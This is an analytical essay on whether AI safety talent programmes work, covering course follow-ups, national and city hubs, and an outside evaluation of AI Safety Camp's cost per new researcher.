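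A second complaint is about pressure. The commenter who had met dozens of people being pushed towards AI, whatever their skills, was not talking only about students, but students are probably the easiest to push. Participants in EA Cambridge's 2021 course liked that the others took AI risk seriously, because it made the problem feel real and less like science fiction. Adam Kaufman, the Harvard student who went on to Redwood, thought that being around clever people who planned careers in AI safety was probably necessary for him to consider one himself. Organisers can fairly regard this as helping people take an unfamiliar argument seriously. But students can also change direction because their closest friends have, without judging the argument themselves, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which has happened.

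The risk to the student is greater when programmes reward speed. BlueDot Impact tells prospective applicants to ask themselves, "Will I act on this fully within six months?" That question makes more sense for a software engineer with savings than for a second-year undergraduate. Kairos seems aware of the difficulty. A commenter on Bergal's post says it has tried to word its decision emails so that people who might be better suited to other work consider it, without discouraging able people who would take a rejection too hard.

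The finding that four universities account for about half of the influence of all groups could justify spending more on those four, or on others like them. However, Rose cautioned that the groups at those four were among the oldest, and that groups at some other top universities began only in 2016 or later. The sample may also be skewed, because the funder invited people its advisers knew, and those advisers probably knew more people from Oxford and Stanford than from Warsaw or Buenos Aires. If the funder spends more at the universities its acquaintances attended and then surveys its acquaintances again, the results will tend to make the spending look effective.

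### BlueDot's 2022 course, two years on

BlueDot's follow-up avoids the worst of the survey problem because it starts with all 342 people who were offered a place. When they applied in 2022, they submitted a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their experience and plans, from which BlueDot estimated that 18 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024, it looked up each person online and sent out a survey. It found 123 working on AI safety more or less full time, an increase of 105. BlueDot reports the 123 as 37% of the cohort, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

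It then divided the 105 by what they had written in their applications. 85 already wanted to work in AI safety and had at least a tentative plan. BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot concluded at one point that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, and at another that none of them would. If all 20 are counted, just under 6% of the participants entered the field because of the course, close to the one in twenty assumed in the invented examples.

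The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. What that bought depends on whom one counts:

| People counted | Number | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered a place | 342 | £440 |
| Added workers in AI safety | 105 | about £1,400 |
| People BlueDot judged would not have entered otherwise | 20 | about £7,500 |
| The same, if BlueDot was right about only three of them | 3 | about £50,000 |

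The £1,400 figure is of little use for judging the course, because it counts all 85 people who already meant to enter the field. The £7,500 figure is much better but rests on BlueDot's judgement about what 20 people would have done without the course. An applicant with no career plan in January 2022 might easily have made one by 2024 anyway, since ChatGPT came out in between and many people became interested in AI without taking a course. On the other hand, some of the 85 might have given up their tentative plans if BlueDot had turned them down, in which case 20 is too low.

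Both figures also leave out much of the time and money involved. BlueDot said in early 2024 that its courses took about five hours a week for two to three months. At that length, 342 people would have spent between 14,000 and 21,000 hours on a course, or roughly eight to eleven years of full-time work. Many participants presumably went on to other programmes before getting a job, and a single MATS fellowship costs more than fifty times as much as a place on the course. A full account would include this time and money and divide the credit among the programmes. It would also include the quality of the 105 people's work and whether they stayed.

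BlueDot could not check whether people who attended more were more likely to enter the field, because in 2022 it had no reliable record of who came to the sessions or did the reading. It fixed this the following year. EA Cambridge had kept better attendance records in 2021, when about 120 of the 168 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions. Its estimate of the effect on careers was weaker, though. Participants reported becoming 10% more likely on average to pursue AI safety, but only 83 filled in the form, and they gave both their "before" and "after" answers after the course ended.

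Even so, the 2022 course was probably worth running, as long as the people it brought in do useful work, because it was cheap enough to justify even if its effects were much smaller than BlueDot thought. If BlueDot was badly wrong and only three of the 20 needed the course, the cost would have been about £50,000 each. That is less than the $80,000 that Arb assumed for one year of an existing researcher's salary, and each of the three might work in the field for several years. If nobody needed the course but it brought forward the 85 other careers by an average of six months, it would have added more than 42 years of work for £150,000.

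### Newer figures

It is harder to say the same of BlueDot today, because it has not published a comparable study of a later cohort. BlueDot Impact stated on its homepage in November 2026 that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist with no connection to any of them, found no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method behind this claim. A commenter used to the standards of global health charities found the lack of evidence from such a prominent organisation "almost hard to believe".

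The claim is hard to reconcile with the size of the field. BlueDot has trained over 10,000 people, and a quarter of them would be more than 2,500. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, estimated that "something like two to three thousand people" were working full time on making AI go well. BlueDot can't have supplied nearly all of them. So the 25% either applies to only some of its graduates or includes many jobs outside full-time AI safety work. Those could include biosecurity jobs, since BlueDot also teaches biosecurity.

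Selection makes the 25% even harder to interpret. BlueDot now chooses people who are already applying for jobs and intend to act within six months, then reports how many have a new role six months later. Many would have found one anyway. Stricter admissions would raise the placement rate even if the teaching had no effect, so the 25% is not comparable with the 2022 results. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the 2022 course, wrote in 2024 that people take such courses because they are already interested, so "you'll never know the counterfactual of which steps they took because of your ...".

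The most recent figure for student groups comes from Kairos, which in 2026 identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for past participants online, and staff checked each result by hand. Kairos calls the retrospective "shallow" and the count conservative, because it included only employers that it considered committed to safety. The total combines Pathfinder with SPAR, its much larger research programme, so it doesn't show how many people came through a university group. Kairos also doesn't give the total number of participants, so the placement rate can't be calculated.

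Kairos believes its programmes were the main cause for a large share of the 80. It cites surveys from before and after each programme, and the many people who had no contact with any other AI safety organisation. That lack of contact reasonably answers worries about double counting, since no other organisation can claim credit for those people. It is weaker evidence that they needed Kairos, because someone who found Kairos first might otherwise have found BlueDot. The rise in SPAR's applications from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months suggests that many people are looking for a way into the field.

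None of the 17 programmes in the audit, which included BlueDot and Pathfinder, had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. ML4Good, an AI safety training organisation outside the audit, responded by publishing its own impact assessment and promising to try a comparison group with its next cohort. BlueDot could make a comparison without waiting for a new cohort, by looking up online the 108 applicants it rejected in 2022, as it did the 342 it accepted. The rejected applicants were presumably weaker on average, so the comparison would overstate the course's effect. But if a third of them had also entered the field, BlueDot would have learned something important about that effect for very little money.

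## What do national and city hubs add?

Someone in Budapest or Sydney can take BlueDot's free online course and learn much the same things as a student in Berkeley, but afterwards they may know nobody nearby who works on AI safety and have little idea which fellowships or employers would consider them. Hubs try to provide those contacts and that advice across a whole city or country. Their paid organisers can stay in touch with someone for years, whereas student organisers graduate and fellowships end within months.

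### What hubs do

A hub can work in the local language and with domestic institutions. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris, which grew out of the student-founded non-profit EffiSciences, runs a newsletter in French and writes for the national press. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* presents an OpinionWay poll in which 8% of French people wanted to speed up AI development and 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it. CeSIA also teaches France's only accredited AI safety courses, at the École normale supérieure in Paris and on a leading master's programme. These courses count towards a degree, so they may attract students who wouldn't join an evening reading group.

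In Australia, Yanni Kyriacos, who directs AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, sent 21 emails to politicians as a test and got meetings with four of them. Kyriacos also held about 45 career-advice calls in ten months and ran online sessions where job seekers could question people who were hiring. Fourteen people came to the session with LawAI, a legal research group, and another 31 watched the recording. Kyriacos thinks the session contributed to more than 65 applications from the region, but dropped the series because it took too much time.

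Hubs can also take on legal work. A researcher who wins a grant may need an organisation to receive the money, and one who works for a foreign team may need a local employer. LISA, the shared office in London, planned to fill both roles because, it argued in its founding announcement, such paperwork distracts promising researchers. CeSIA relied on similar help, taking donations through EffiSciences until it could register separately.

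Hubs are different from government AI safety institutes, which often have similar names. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, has priority access to leading models, and informs governments about what advanced AI can do. Canada's institute also funds research through CIFAR, a research organisation. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, reports that this programme awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects in its first year. Most hubs lack this kind of access and money. They spend their time finding and helping people, some of whom later work for the institutes. LISA lists the British institute among the employers that have hired its residents.

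### Building hubs across Europe

Outside London, Europe's AI safety community is scattered. In 2025 an organiser in Zürich proposed connecting it from the bottom up. Volunteers would start a group in one city to test local interest using few resources. Successful groups would grow into national organisations with paid staff, which would then form an international network that could fund new groups where none existed.

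The organiser thought the national level mattered most, because each country has its own politics, universities and companies. A national body can also start without a strong city group. In Bulgaria, volunteers began with online courses for the whole country in 2024 and only later built an in-person group in Sofia. EffiSciences worked across four French universities from the start.

ENAIS, the European network launched in 2023, had tried to start at the international level. Besides the member database and map, its founders hoped to help independent researchers find funding and a legal employer, and to support new co-working spaces. They did not yet have money for permanent staff, and told anyone interested in working there not to quit their current job.

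ENAIS's largest project was AIS Collab, which coordinates introductory courses run by local groups. By 2025, it had reached thousands of participants (gergo and ENAIS, 2025, *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director (apply by 20th October)*). ENAIS had also helped start AI Safety Dublin and a Dutch network. It holds monthly calls for European organisers and offers advice to anyone running a city or national group, but reserves most of its hands-on help for people who might do the work for at least 20 hours a week. It particularly wants experienced professionals to start hubs, because it expects them to attract others like themselves.

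The network has remained small. The director's job was a six-month contract for 20 to 25 hours a week at €25 to €40 an hour, or €13,000 to €26,000 in total. For its winter 2026 course, ENAIS told local organisers that it could not afford to pay facilitators. Kairos, by comparison, has about $25 million a year. The organiser in Zürich thought that ENAIS had stayed small because it lacked funding and because the national organisations were still too weak to support a network. If so, ENAIS needs stronger national organisations in order to grow, but strengthening them is one of its main purposes.

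ENAIS's most ambitious proposal was for a group in Brussels, home of the EU's main institutions. Gergő Gáspár, then co-director of ENAIS, pointed out that the city had several think tanks working on AI safety but no established group with paid staff. The think tanks' senior people were too busy to teach newcomers, but a full-time organiser could draw on them to run courses for hundreds of professionals a year, start university groups, and host private dinners like those an organiser in Washington had found useful. The group would leave lobbying to the think tanks, which Gáspár thought could do it better.

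Gáspár warned that the risks were "significantly higher" than for a hub elsewhere. He invited criticism of the plan and asked anyone who thought it would do more harm than good to write in, anonymously if they preferred. He did not spell out the risks, but the obvious one is that a clumsy organiser could give officials a poor impression of the whole subject. A bad course could do more harm in Brussels than in most cities because the participants might be drafting the rules for AI companies, and the think tanks would have to deal with the consequences.

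There was also some overlap with existing work. A former participant in a fellowship on EU technology policy replied that the fellowship already took about 12 people from 300 applicants, trained them for eight weeks and helped many of them into six-month placements. A Brussels hub could still help the many applicants who were turned down, though the fellowship has probably already chosen some of the strongest.

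### Hubs in Budapest, Paris, Sydney and Cape Town

AI Safety Hungary, a small hub, had five staff in late 2024, equivalent to about 2.2 full-time employees, according to EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary's *Growing together*. It ran its introductory course four times between autumn 2023 and the end of 2024. Advertising on social media, with budgets that began below $250 per campaign, helped raise applications from 38 in the first round to 136 in the last, but the number of people who finished fell from 16 to 14. Across all four rounds, 378 people applied and 69 finished.

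Adverts did bring in 23 participants whom facilitators later described as promising. Lectures attracted few people and led to few course sign-ups. The organisers regretted helping to run a policy hackathon, where they found it hard to keep the discussion of AI safety accurate. They also admitted that they had not consistently given promising participants career support, a central part of their plan. They believed most of their impact came from helping "a small number of highly talented individuals" into jobs, but they did not say how many people this was or include a budget.

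CeSIA began with more money and broader aims. In 2024 it planned to spend about $338,000 in its first year, including salaries for the equivalent of six full-time staff. It would train researchers, build tests for AI safeguards, advise policymakers and campaign in the press. By then, EffiSciences had reached more than 1,000 students in two years. By its own count, it had "oriented" more than 30 towards AI safety careers, but it did not say how many had found jobs.

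Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind asked whether such a small organisation could do all this at once. CeSIA's head of operations agreed that it might have to drop something, but argued that the technical work gave it credibility with public bodies and that training brought in volunteers. Two years later, it was still doing most of these things with a team of seven. Its director, Segerie, helps evaluate the EU's code of practice for AI companies and initiated a call for international limits on AI endorsed by 12 Nobel laureates (Segerie 2026). If that influence is real, a count of students who found jobs would leave out most of CeSIA's value.

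AI Safety ANZ had one paid employee in March 2025, when Kyriacos asked for $121,070 to keep it running for another year. In the previous nine months, more than 350 people had attended its meetups in six cities. Kyriacos estimated that these events created over 700 connections at no more than $6 each. Meetups are cheap by this estimate, but a connection could be anything from the start of a research project to small talk. The most specific career result in the application was one candidate who reached a work trial. The hub seems to have found more money, since its *Travel grants for New Zealand's inaugural AI Safety Conference* describes it paying for the venue and the organisers' salaries.

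One of its founders, Chris Leong, also helps run the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship. For seven weeks, fellows spend two days a week working on a project and discussing how AI might develop. They get free lunches and computing but no stipend or accommodation. Three of the five people in the first in-person cohort now work in AI safety, though the organisers say this is "certainly not counterfactual impact". Much larger programmes often omit this caveat.

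In Cape Town, AI Safety South Africa runs a fellowship on cooperation between AI systems and people. According to its *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the hub handles operations, the University of Cape Town provides research positions, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which is based abroad, supplies mentors and sets the research direction. Fellows can therefore work with international researchers without moving to Britain or the United States. In *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the hub's executive director told the Cooperative AI Foundation that the fellowship had produced "phenomenal outcomes". The fellowship ended only in 2026, so it is too early to judge its effect on careers.

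The same university hosts a separate African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, part of a development programme backed by the Canadian government. The hub's *About the Hub* lists 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. Its emphasis differs from that of most hubs. According to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* (2025), the hub is meant to bring African priorities into global debates and strengthen democratic resilience.

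### Shared offices in London and Berkeley

LISA and Constellation are hubs too, but they are in cities that already have many employers, and they mainly serve people who have started working in the field. LISA opened in September 2023 and soon housed Apollo Research, BlueDot, ARENA (a course in machine learning engineering for safety research) and part of MATS. It charges long-term residents according to their circumstances. Its main funder is Open Philanthropy, whose *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) lists a grant of £1,268,000 in addition to earlier grants of £563,600 and £640,000.

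An office helps by letting people meet by chance. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, the head of one resident organisation recalls meeting its first full-time research hire, an ARENA graduate, at the office. LISA also reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government have hired its residents, but it does not say how many they hired or how many people have worked at LISA in total.

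Constellation is much larger. Its website lists 34 staff, and it receives more than 300 visitors a week, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. It runs fellowships, an incubator for new organisations and a residency for generalists, and one team arranges visits for senior decision-makers who want to learn about the risks of AI.

The figures that the five best-documented hubs have given about themselves are hard to compare:

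| Hub | Paid staff | Money | People served | Career outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Hungary, 2023–24 | About 2.2 full-time equivalents | Not stated | 69 finished the introductory course | "A small number" |
| CeSIA, 2024 | About 6 full-time equivalents | $338,000 planned | Over 1,000 students in two years | Over 30 "oriented" towards the field |
| AI Safety ANZ, 2024–25 | 1 | $121,070 requested | Over 350 at meetups | One work trial |
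| LISA | Not stated | £1,268,000 grant in 2025 | Not stated | Some hires, no total |
| Constellation | 34 | Not stated | Over 300 visitors a week | Over 80% of first Astra fellows in safety jobs |

The table can't show which hub is best value, partly because the people LISA and Constellation admit have often already been through a selective programme, whereas anyone can come to a meetup in Brisbane. Constellation's 80% figure also covers only one fellowship, which leaves out most of the people who use the building.

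Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, argued in a comment on Kyriacos's *Bridge Funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)* that shared offices have "a strong track record", citing METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and began at Constellation, and Apollo, which worked from LISA, the London office. But MATS can also claim credit for Apollo. Kidd was also on LISA's founding team and advises AI Safety ANZ, and disclosed the advisory role when giving Kyriacos the money.

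### Should people stay or move?

Kyriacos wanted $31,002 a year for eight desks at the University of Sydney. The university offered to pay half the running costs and spend about $100,000 fitting out the room. Kidd thought this was cheap and paid for the first two months. MATS had accepted about 12 Australians, roughly 4% of its alumni, and Kidd said they had done very well. Kidd also saw an advantage in how easily Australians can get visas to work in Britain and the United States.

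This is good evidence that Australia has talented people, but weaker evidence that they need a hub. Until May 2024 the local organisers together spent less than ten hours a week on AI Safety ANZ, so most of the 12 may have found MATS without much help.

Kidd's point about visas also conflicts with the hub's goal of creating AI safety jobs and organisations in Australia and New Zealand. A graduate who leaves for Berkeley is a success if the purpose is to get more good research done anywhere, but not if it is to give Australia experts who can advise its government. Successful organisers leave too. Constellation's staff include a former executive director of Meridian, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, England, and someone who built up MATS's London programme.

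Staying is difficult when there are so few jobs. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel*, a survey of 37 people who worked in AI safety or wanted to, asked how much various barriers had held them back, on a scale up to 5. A lack of well-paid local jobs scored highest, at 3.11, followed by a lack of mentors at 3.03. A lack of local networks scored 2.33, and difficulty getting career advice scored 1.75. Meetups and advice calls are the easiest things for a hub to provide, but these answers suggest they don't address the main problem. But the sample was small, and people in touch with local organisers may have scored advice low because they already had it.

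The best argument for having hubs in many countries is that they can find people for government work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety (2026)*, a review of hiring across the field, explains that policy jobs usually require people to live near the government concerned, and that some require citizenship or a security clearance. A researcher can move to London, but a British policy expert can't easily go to work inside the Hungarian or South African government. Someone already living there has to do that work, and a local hub is well placed to find them. This argument is strongest in countries whose decisions affect AI companies. It clearly applies to France, and perhaps to Australia, which Kidd thought might help broker treaties between the United States and China.

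Hubs also matter to people who can't move. A reader of the hiring review complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, particularly Britain, and leave out "the global majority", and that the few open to applicants from anywhere are for technical people. That may be too harsh on programmes such as SPAR, which is remote, and Astra, which helps with visas, but applicants can still be refused a visa, and remote mentoring doesn't provide a salary. Hubs have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Sydney fellowship, for example, can't help with visas and holds foreign applicants to a much higher standard.

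Chinasa Okolo, who founded the AI policy organisation Technecultura, raised a deeper objection at an African Hub event covered by iAfrica, saying that Western approaches to AI safety "often exclude the lived realities of the Global South". Okolo wanted evaluations in more languages and investment in regional infrastructure. On this view, a hub that only teaches a syllabus from London and sends its best students there leaves much of the problem unaddressed. Coefficient Giving might judge an African hub's success differently, because it is paying to prevent a global catastrophe, and where the researchers live matters less for that.

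Despite these doubts, a small hub doesn't need to achieve much to be worth its cost. The $121,070 that Kyriacos requested would pay for about a year and a half of a researcher's work at Arb's figure of $80,000 a year. If the hub caused one person a year to enter the field and do good work for two years, it would roughly justify the money, ignoring the cost of any later fellowship. AI Safety ANZ may well do better than that, but neither it nor the other small hubs have reported anything that shows they do.

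### Records that hubs could keep

The Hungarian groups have made a useful start by recording who went to effective altruism conferences. They counted about 68 attendances between September 2023 and November 2024 and judged that about 45 would not have happened without the groups. An organiser in a small community often knows each person well enough to make a reasonable guess, but it would be better to ask attendees before the conference how they heard about it and whether they would have gone anyway.

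Hubs could do the same for careers. When someone first books an advice call or applies for a course, the organiser could record their job, plans and any other programmes they have joined. The organiser could then note each referral to a fellowship or employer and its outcome, and look the person up online a year or two later. Recording which country people ended up in would show how many of those a hub trained were working at home and how many had left.

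AI Safety Hungary could begin by looking up everyone who submitted the 378 applications it has received, as BlueDot did with its 2022 cohort. At five minutes each, that would take about 32 hours, less than a working week for one person. If people who finished the course had entered the field no more often than the other applicants, the organisers would have good reason to spend less time on courses and more on the career support they had neglected.

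## What did the outside evaluation of AI Safety Camp find?

AI Safety Camp paid Arb Research $10,000 to find out what its participants did after the camp, whereas BlueDot and Kairos looked up their own participants. In January 2024, Holton and Yagudin of Arb estimated that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would otherwise not have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. The camp was then running out of money, and it quoted the cost figure in its appeal to donors.

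### How the camp works

AI Safety Camp began with ten days in a hostel on Gran Canaria, but it now takes place online and lasts about three months. Prospective project leads submit proposals, and the organisers publish the ones they accept. Applicants then choose which projects to apply for, and each lead picks a team. According to AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, teams for 2026 worked from 12 January to 19 April, met weekly, and each member worked ten hours a week. The total is about 140 hours per person, which can fit around a degree or a job.

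AI Safety Camp accepts project leads who are not established researchers if they have spent a year on a PhD, done a research internship at an AI safety organisation or completed a similar programme, including an earlier camp. Leads can use someone else's idea for the project, but they must work on it themselves for at least ten hours a week. For the 2026 edition, the organiser in charge of research projects accepted 19 of 31 proposals.

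The projects vary widely. One 2026 team planned to simulate a market in permits for training large AI models, to see how well the market would work if regulators could not monitor everyone. Another planned to test whether AI agents collude when they compete in a market, and a third planned to start a YouTube channel about losing control of AI and reach 1,000 subscribers. The organisers require only that a project could plausibly reduce the risk from AI under some reasonable set of assumptions. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, has described her approach as "lets try everything", because she thinks that nobody may have thought of the solution to alignment yet.

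This design saves senior researchers time. Linsefors argued that once MATS has taken the best-known mentors and the strongest applicants, dozens of people are still willing to supervise and hundreds of applicants are still worth supervising. The camp gives these less prominent leads people to help with their projects. The risk is that beginners end up leading other beginners. The organisers try to reduce it by helping leads write a detailed plan before anyone joins, because they think running one planned project is easier than being a general mentor.

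### Eleven camps on very little money

The early camps met in person, the third in a Spanish hotel, but the fourth moved online in 2020 when the pandemic began. Attendance rose from 32 in the fourth camp to 130 in the ninth, not counting project leads. Established researchers proposed the projects for the sixth camp, but by 2023 the camp relied on lesser-known leads, which let it grow without finding more senior mentors.

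Its income did not grow as steadily. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen recalls running the third and fourth camps with very little money, then receiving $120,000 from two funds in 2021. The camp's finances got much worse when FTX collapsed in 2022. The camp had received grants that came from FTX, and the organisers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it.

Ellen and Linsefors ran the ninth camp, in early 2024, without pay. It had 130 participants on 26 projects, and the organisers warned that they would not run a tenth without funding. One private donor had given €5,000 and five others had pledged $7,000 through Manifund, a crowdfunding site, but the pledges would lapse unless the Manifund total reached $28,000. Even $28,000 would have paid only for a minimal camp, in which the organisers helped project leads for the first two and a half months and the leads then continued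 on their own.

The camp survived and raised $65,500 on Manifund, $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $7,500 from other donors in 2024. The tenth edition attracted 405 applications for 32 projects, 65% more applications than the year before. AI Safety Camp (2025) reports that its projects led to published papers, follow-up grants and some moves into full-time safety work.

The organisers sought $300,000 for the eleventh edition, mostly for stipends, and raised $45,115 on Manifund. They still ran it, with 27 public projects. Linsefors had stepped down by then, saying that she was tired of organising and that nothing was wrong with the camp. AI Safety Camp was still looking for money to recruit a third organiser, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match up to $110,000 in donations. In 2026 the camp asked for $126,000 to cover the basic costs of a twelfth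 edition.

### How Arb counted new researchers

Arb mainly counted new researchers, using two sources of data. It also looked at the papers, collaborations and jobs that followed from the camp.

The first was a survey of people from every camp, of whom 24 replied, about a tenth of all participants. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them towards it, but that they were already heading that way. Four out of 24 is 17%, which is almost certainly too high, since people who owe their career to a camp are more likely to answer its survey. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate would be four out of 249, or 1.6%, so the survey alone leaves a tenfold range. Holton and Yagudin also refer elsewhere to five respondents who called the camp pivotal, which would raise the 17% to 21%.

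To get around this, Arb looked up 101 participants from camps 4 to 6, whether or not they had answered the survey. These camps were all online and had ended long enough ago for people to have published since. Twenty-one of the 101 participants had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting papers that came out of the camp project itself.

Some of the 21 had already done research in AI or a related field, so a first paper was not much of a change for them. Removing these people left Arb with eight out of 101 (7.9%) who "plausibly changed their career trajectory" after the camp. Arb considered this the most reasonable of its figures and estimated, with 70% confidence, that future camps would have a conversion rate of 5–10%.

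The estimate rests on only eight of the 101 people. If the 101 are treated as a sample of the people such camps attract, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 15%. A 70% interval would be about 5% to 11%, almost exactly Arb's range. Arb's range therefore allows for chance in who attended, but not for doubt about whether the eight needed the camp.

That doubt is considerable. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, some of whom might have entered the field without it. The camps they tracked ran between 2020 and 2022, just before a surge of interest in AI that also complicates BlueDot's figures. A first paper on AI may also not be about safety.

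But the method also leaves people out of the 21, such as those who went into policy, ran an organisation or joined a company that publishes little. Holton had expected that nearly everyone was already on their way into the field, and was surprised to find several clear examples of people who changed direction.

### What a new researcher cost

The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. The smallest budget paid two organisers for four months and included no stipends for participants, while more than half of the largest went on stipends. Arb assumed about 100 participants a year, so a conversion rate of 5–10% would produce five to ten new researchers. The table shows Arb's four results, followed by the same calculation for both ends of the 95% interval and for the lowest reading of the survey.

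| Conversion rate | Cost per new researcher at $60,000 a year | Cost per new researcher at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Arb's high rate) | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% (Arb's low rate) | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 15% (top of the interval) | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 4% (bottom of the interval) | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| 1.6% (lowest reading of the survey) | about $38,000 | about $188,000 |

Arb's own results range from $6,000 to $60,000, but its summary gives only the middle two, $12,000 and $30,000. These pair the cheap camp with the low rate and the expensive camp with the high rate. This pairing would make sense if stipends and extra staff doubled the number of people who changed career, but Arb had no evidence that they do. A donor who read only the summary would have thought the estimate much more precise than it was. With the 95% interval, the range is $4,000 to $75,000.

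The camp raised $103,000 in 2024, which gives a rough budget and narrows the range again. If that paid for a camp of 100 people and eight of them changed career, each career change cost about $13,000. The 4–15% interval for the share who change career gives a range of $7,000 to $26,000. Arb's headline figure looks about right for the camp's recent budgets if the newer camps lead participants to change career as often as camps 4 to 6 did.

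The camp also takes up participants' time. At 140 hours each, 100 participants put in 14,000 hours, or around eight years of full-time work, which is about a year for each new researcher. They presumably learned something in that time, and a few produced useful research. The camp's cost also leaves out later training. One alumnus described spending four months on a camp project and skilling up, attending two rounds of MATS, and then living on research grants that would last nearly two years in all. The camp got him started, but other funders paid far more for his later training and research.

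Arb compared its figure with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks. Grants for people to build their skills worked out at $53,000 a year, so even if every grant produced a new researcher, the camp's cost per new researcher would be similar or lower. Ryan Kidd of MATS disliked this kind of comparison. He argued that mentoring is scarcer than money and that programmes at different stages depend on one another, so a donor should ask how well each does its own part. Linsefors agreed that the camp and MATS do different things but rejected the idea of stages, because camp participants range from newcomers to people returning to lead a project.

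Commenters on the assessment also tried to convert the cost into years of research. One of the Arb authors first assumed that a new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of work, which gives 333 years of research per $1 million. Someone objected that the Center for AI Safety model they were borrowing discounts research by 20% a year and values a research engineer at a tenth of a research scientist. Discounting reduces the ten years to about 4.5. If half the recruits become scientists and the rest count for nothing, the result is 333 × 0.45 ÷ 2, or about 75 years per $1 million. The Arb author added that a three-year delay before people start work would halve it again.

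That leaves about 38 years per $1 million, or $26,000 for each year of research. That cost is still much less than the $80,000 Arb gave as the cost of funding a researcher for a year, but the two aren't directly comparable, because somebody also has to pay the new researcher's salary.

### Can the result be trusted?

The camp paid for the assessment, and Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp. Yagudin is one of the assessment's two authors, and Leech appears in it as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced. The camp also lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of its conversations. Arb disclosed most of this in a note added after publication. According to the note, Holton investigated independently, and the directors and the organisers were invited to comment on a draft.

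A critic of the funding appeal said the result should be discounted, partly because the evaluation had been commissioned. An alumnus agreed that an independent report would be better evidence, but asked who would have paid for one. Linsefors and Ellen have said they wanted an honest answer and did not try to influence it.

The conflict of interest probably matters less than it could have, because Arb showed its working. Readers can see that it rejected the survey's 17% as too high and narrowed 21 people to the eight it judged had really changed direction. Bias could still have affected those judgements, since Arb did not publish its reasons for each person, and counting two more or two fewer people would move the rate by two percentage points.

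The critic's better objection was that Arb counted researchers without assessing the value of their research. Holton and Yagudin accept this, and say they avoided judging quality because it is so hard to tell how much a piece of work contributes to safety. Arb's method therefore gives an excellent first paper the same weight as a forgettable one. If a few people do most of the valuable work, as the critic argued, the number of new researchers could double without adding much valuable work.

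Follow-up grants suggest that the value of camp projects is indeed very uneven. Ellen lists about $1.4 million in such funding. A project from the eighth camp on policy for high-risk AI received $594,000 from four funders, and a project arguing that advanced AI can't be controlled, which Ellen leads, received $305,000. Together they account for about 65% of the money. Grants reflect what funders like rather than how good the research is, but few other measures are available.

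So it matters a lot whether the most successful alumni needed the camp. Linsefors recognised this and asked Arb to interview them for a second report. In its first report, Arb named Lucius Bushnaq, a research scientist at Apollo Research, as apparently the most impactful of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Bushnaq later wrote that without the sixth camp he would probably have started working in AI safety at least a year later, and might never have started. His camp project continued for two more years, first on grants and then at Apollo.

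Other alumni describe a similar effect. JJ Hepburn, who attended the third camp and helped organise the fourth, thinks it led him to start working full-time in AI safety at least 18 months earlier. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, guesses that he would otherwise have entered the field at least a year later. Marcel Mir joined the ninth camp straight after a law degree, worked on a proposal about copyright and training data under the EU's AI Act, and was about to move to Brussels for a policy job.

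These people were supporting a fundraiser, and those who got nothing out of the camp had no reason to comment. The supporters' comments still suggest that Arb measured the wrong thing, or at least only part of the camp's effect. Hepburn and Gil believe the camp sped up their careers, which Arb's method doesn't count. If a camp of 100 people brought ten careers forward by a year each, it would add ten years of work for $60,000 to $300,000, even if it converted nobody.

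Some of the camp's other claims need more caution. Ellen's list of alumni's later jobs includes co-founding Apollo, which two of them did. One of the two, Marius Hobbhahn, credits MATS for Apollo's existence. The camp may well have helped him, but we can't tell how much from a list of later jobs.

### Were the later camps worse?

Arb surveyed people from every camp, but its main estimate uses tracking data only up to the sixth, which ended in 2022. Funders disagree mainly about the later camps. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund before the 2023 edition. He felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps, but was unexcited by almost all the new research leads and their plans. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, then recommended against funding the camp at all. He thought the leads had become much worse, so the success of past camps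 was no longer a good guide to how future ones would do.

The critic of the 2024 appeal made a similar argument based on publications. Only two of the papers that the camp listed dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop, although the most recent camp had 52 participants. The alumnus who had defended the assessment replied that the camp had listed only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had hardly fallen. Linsefors added that the list covered only papers written as camp projects, and that most of the benefit comes from what people learn and do later. Both replies are fair, and eight papers are too few to show whether the rate fell.

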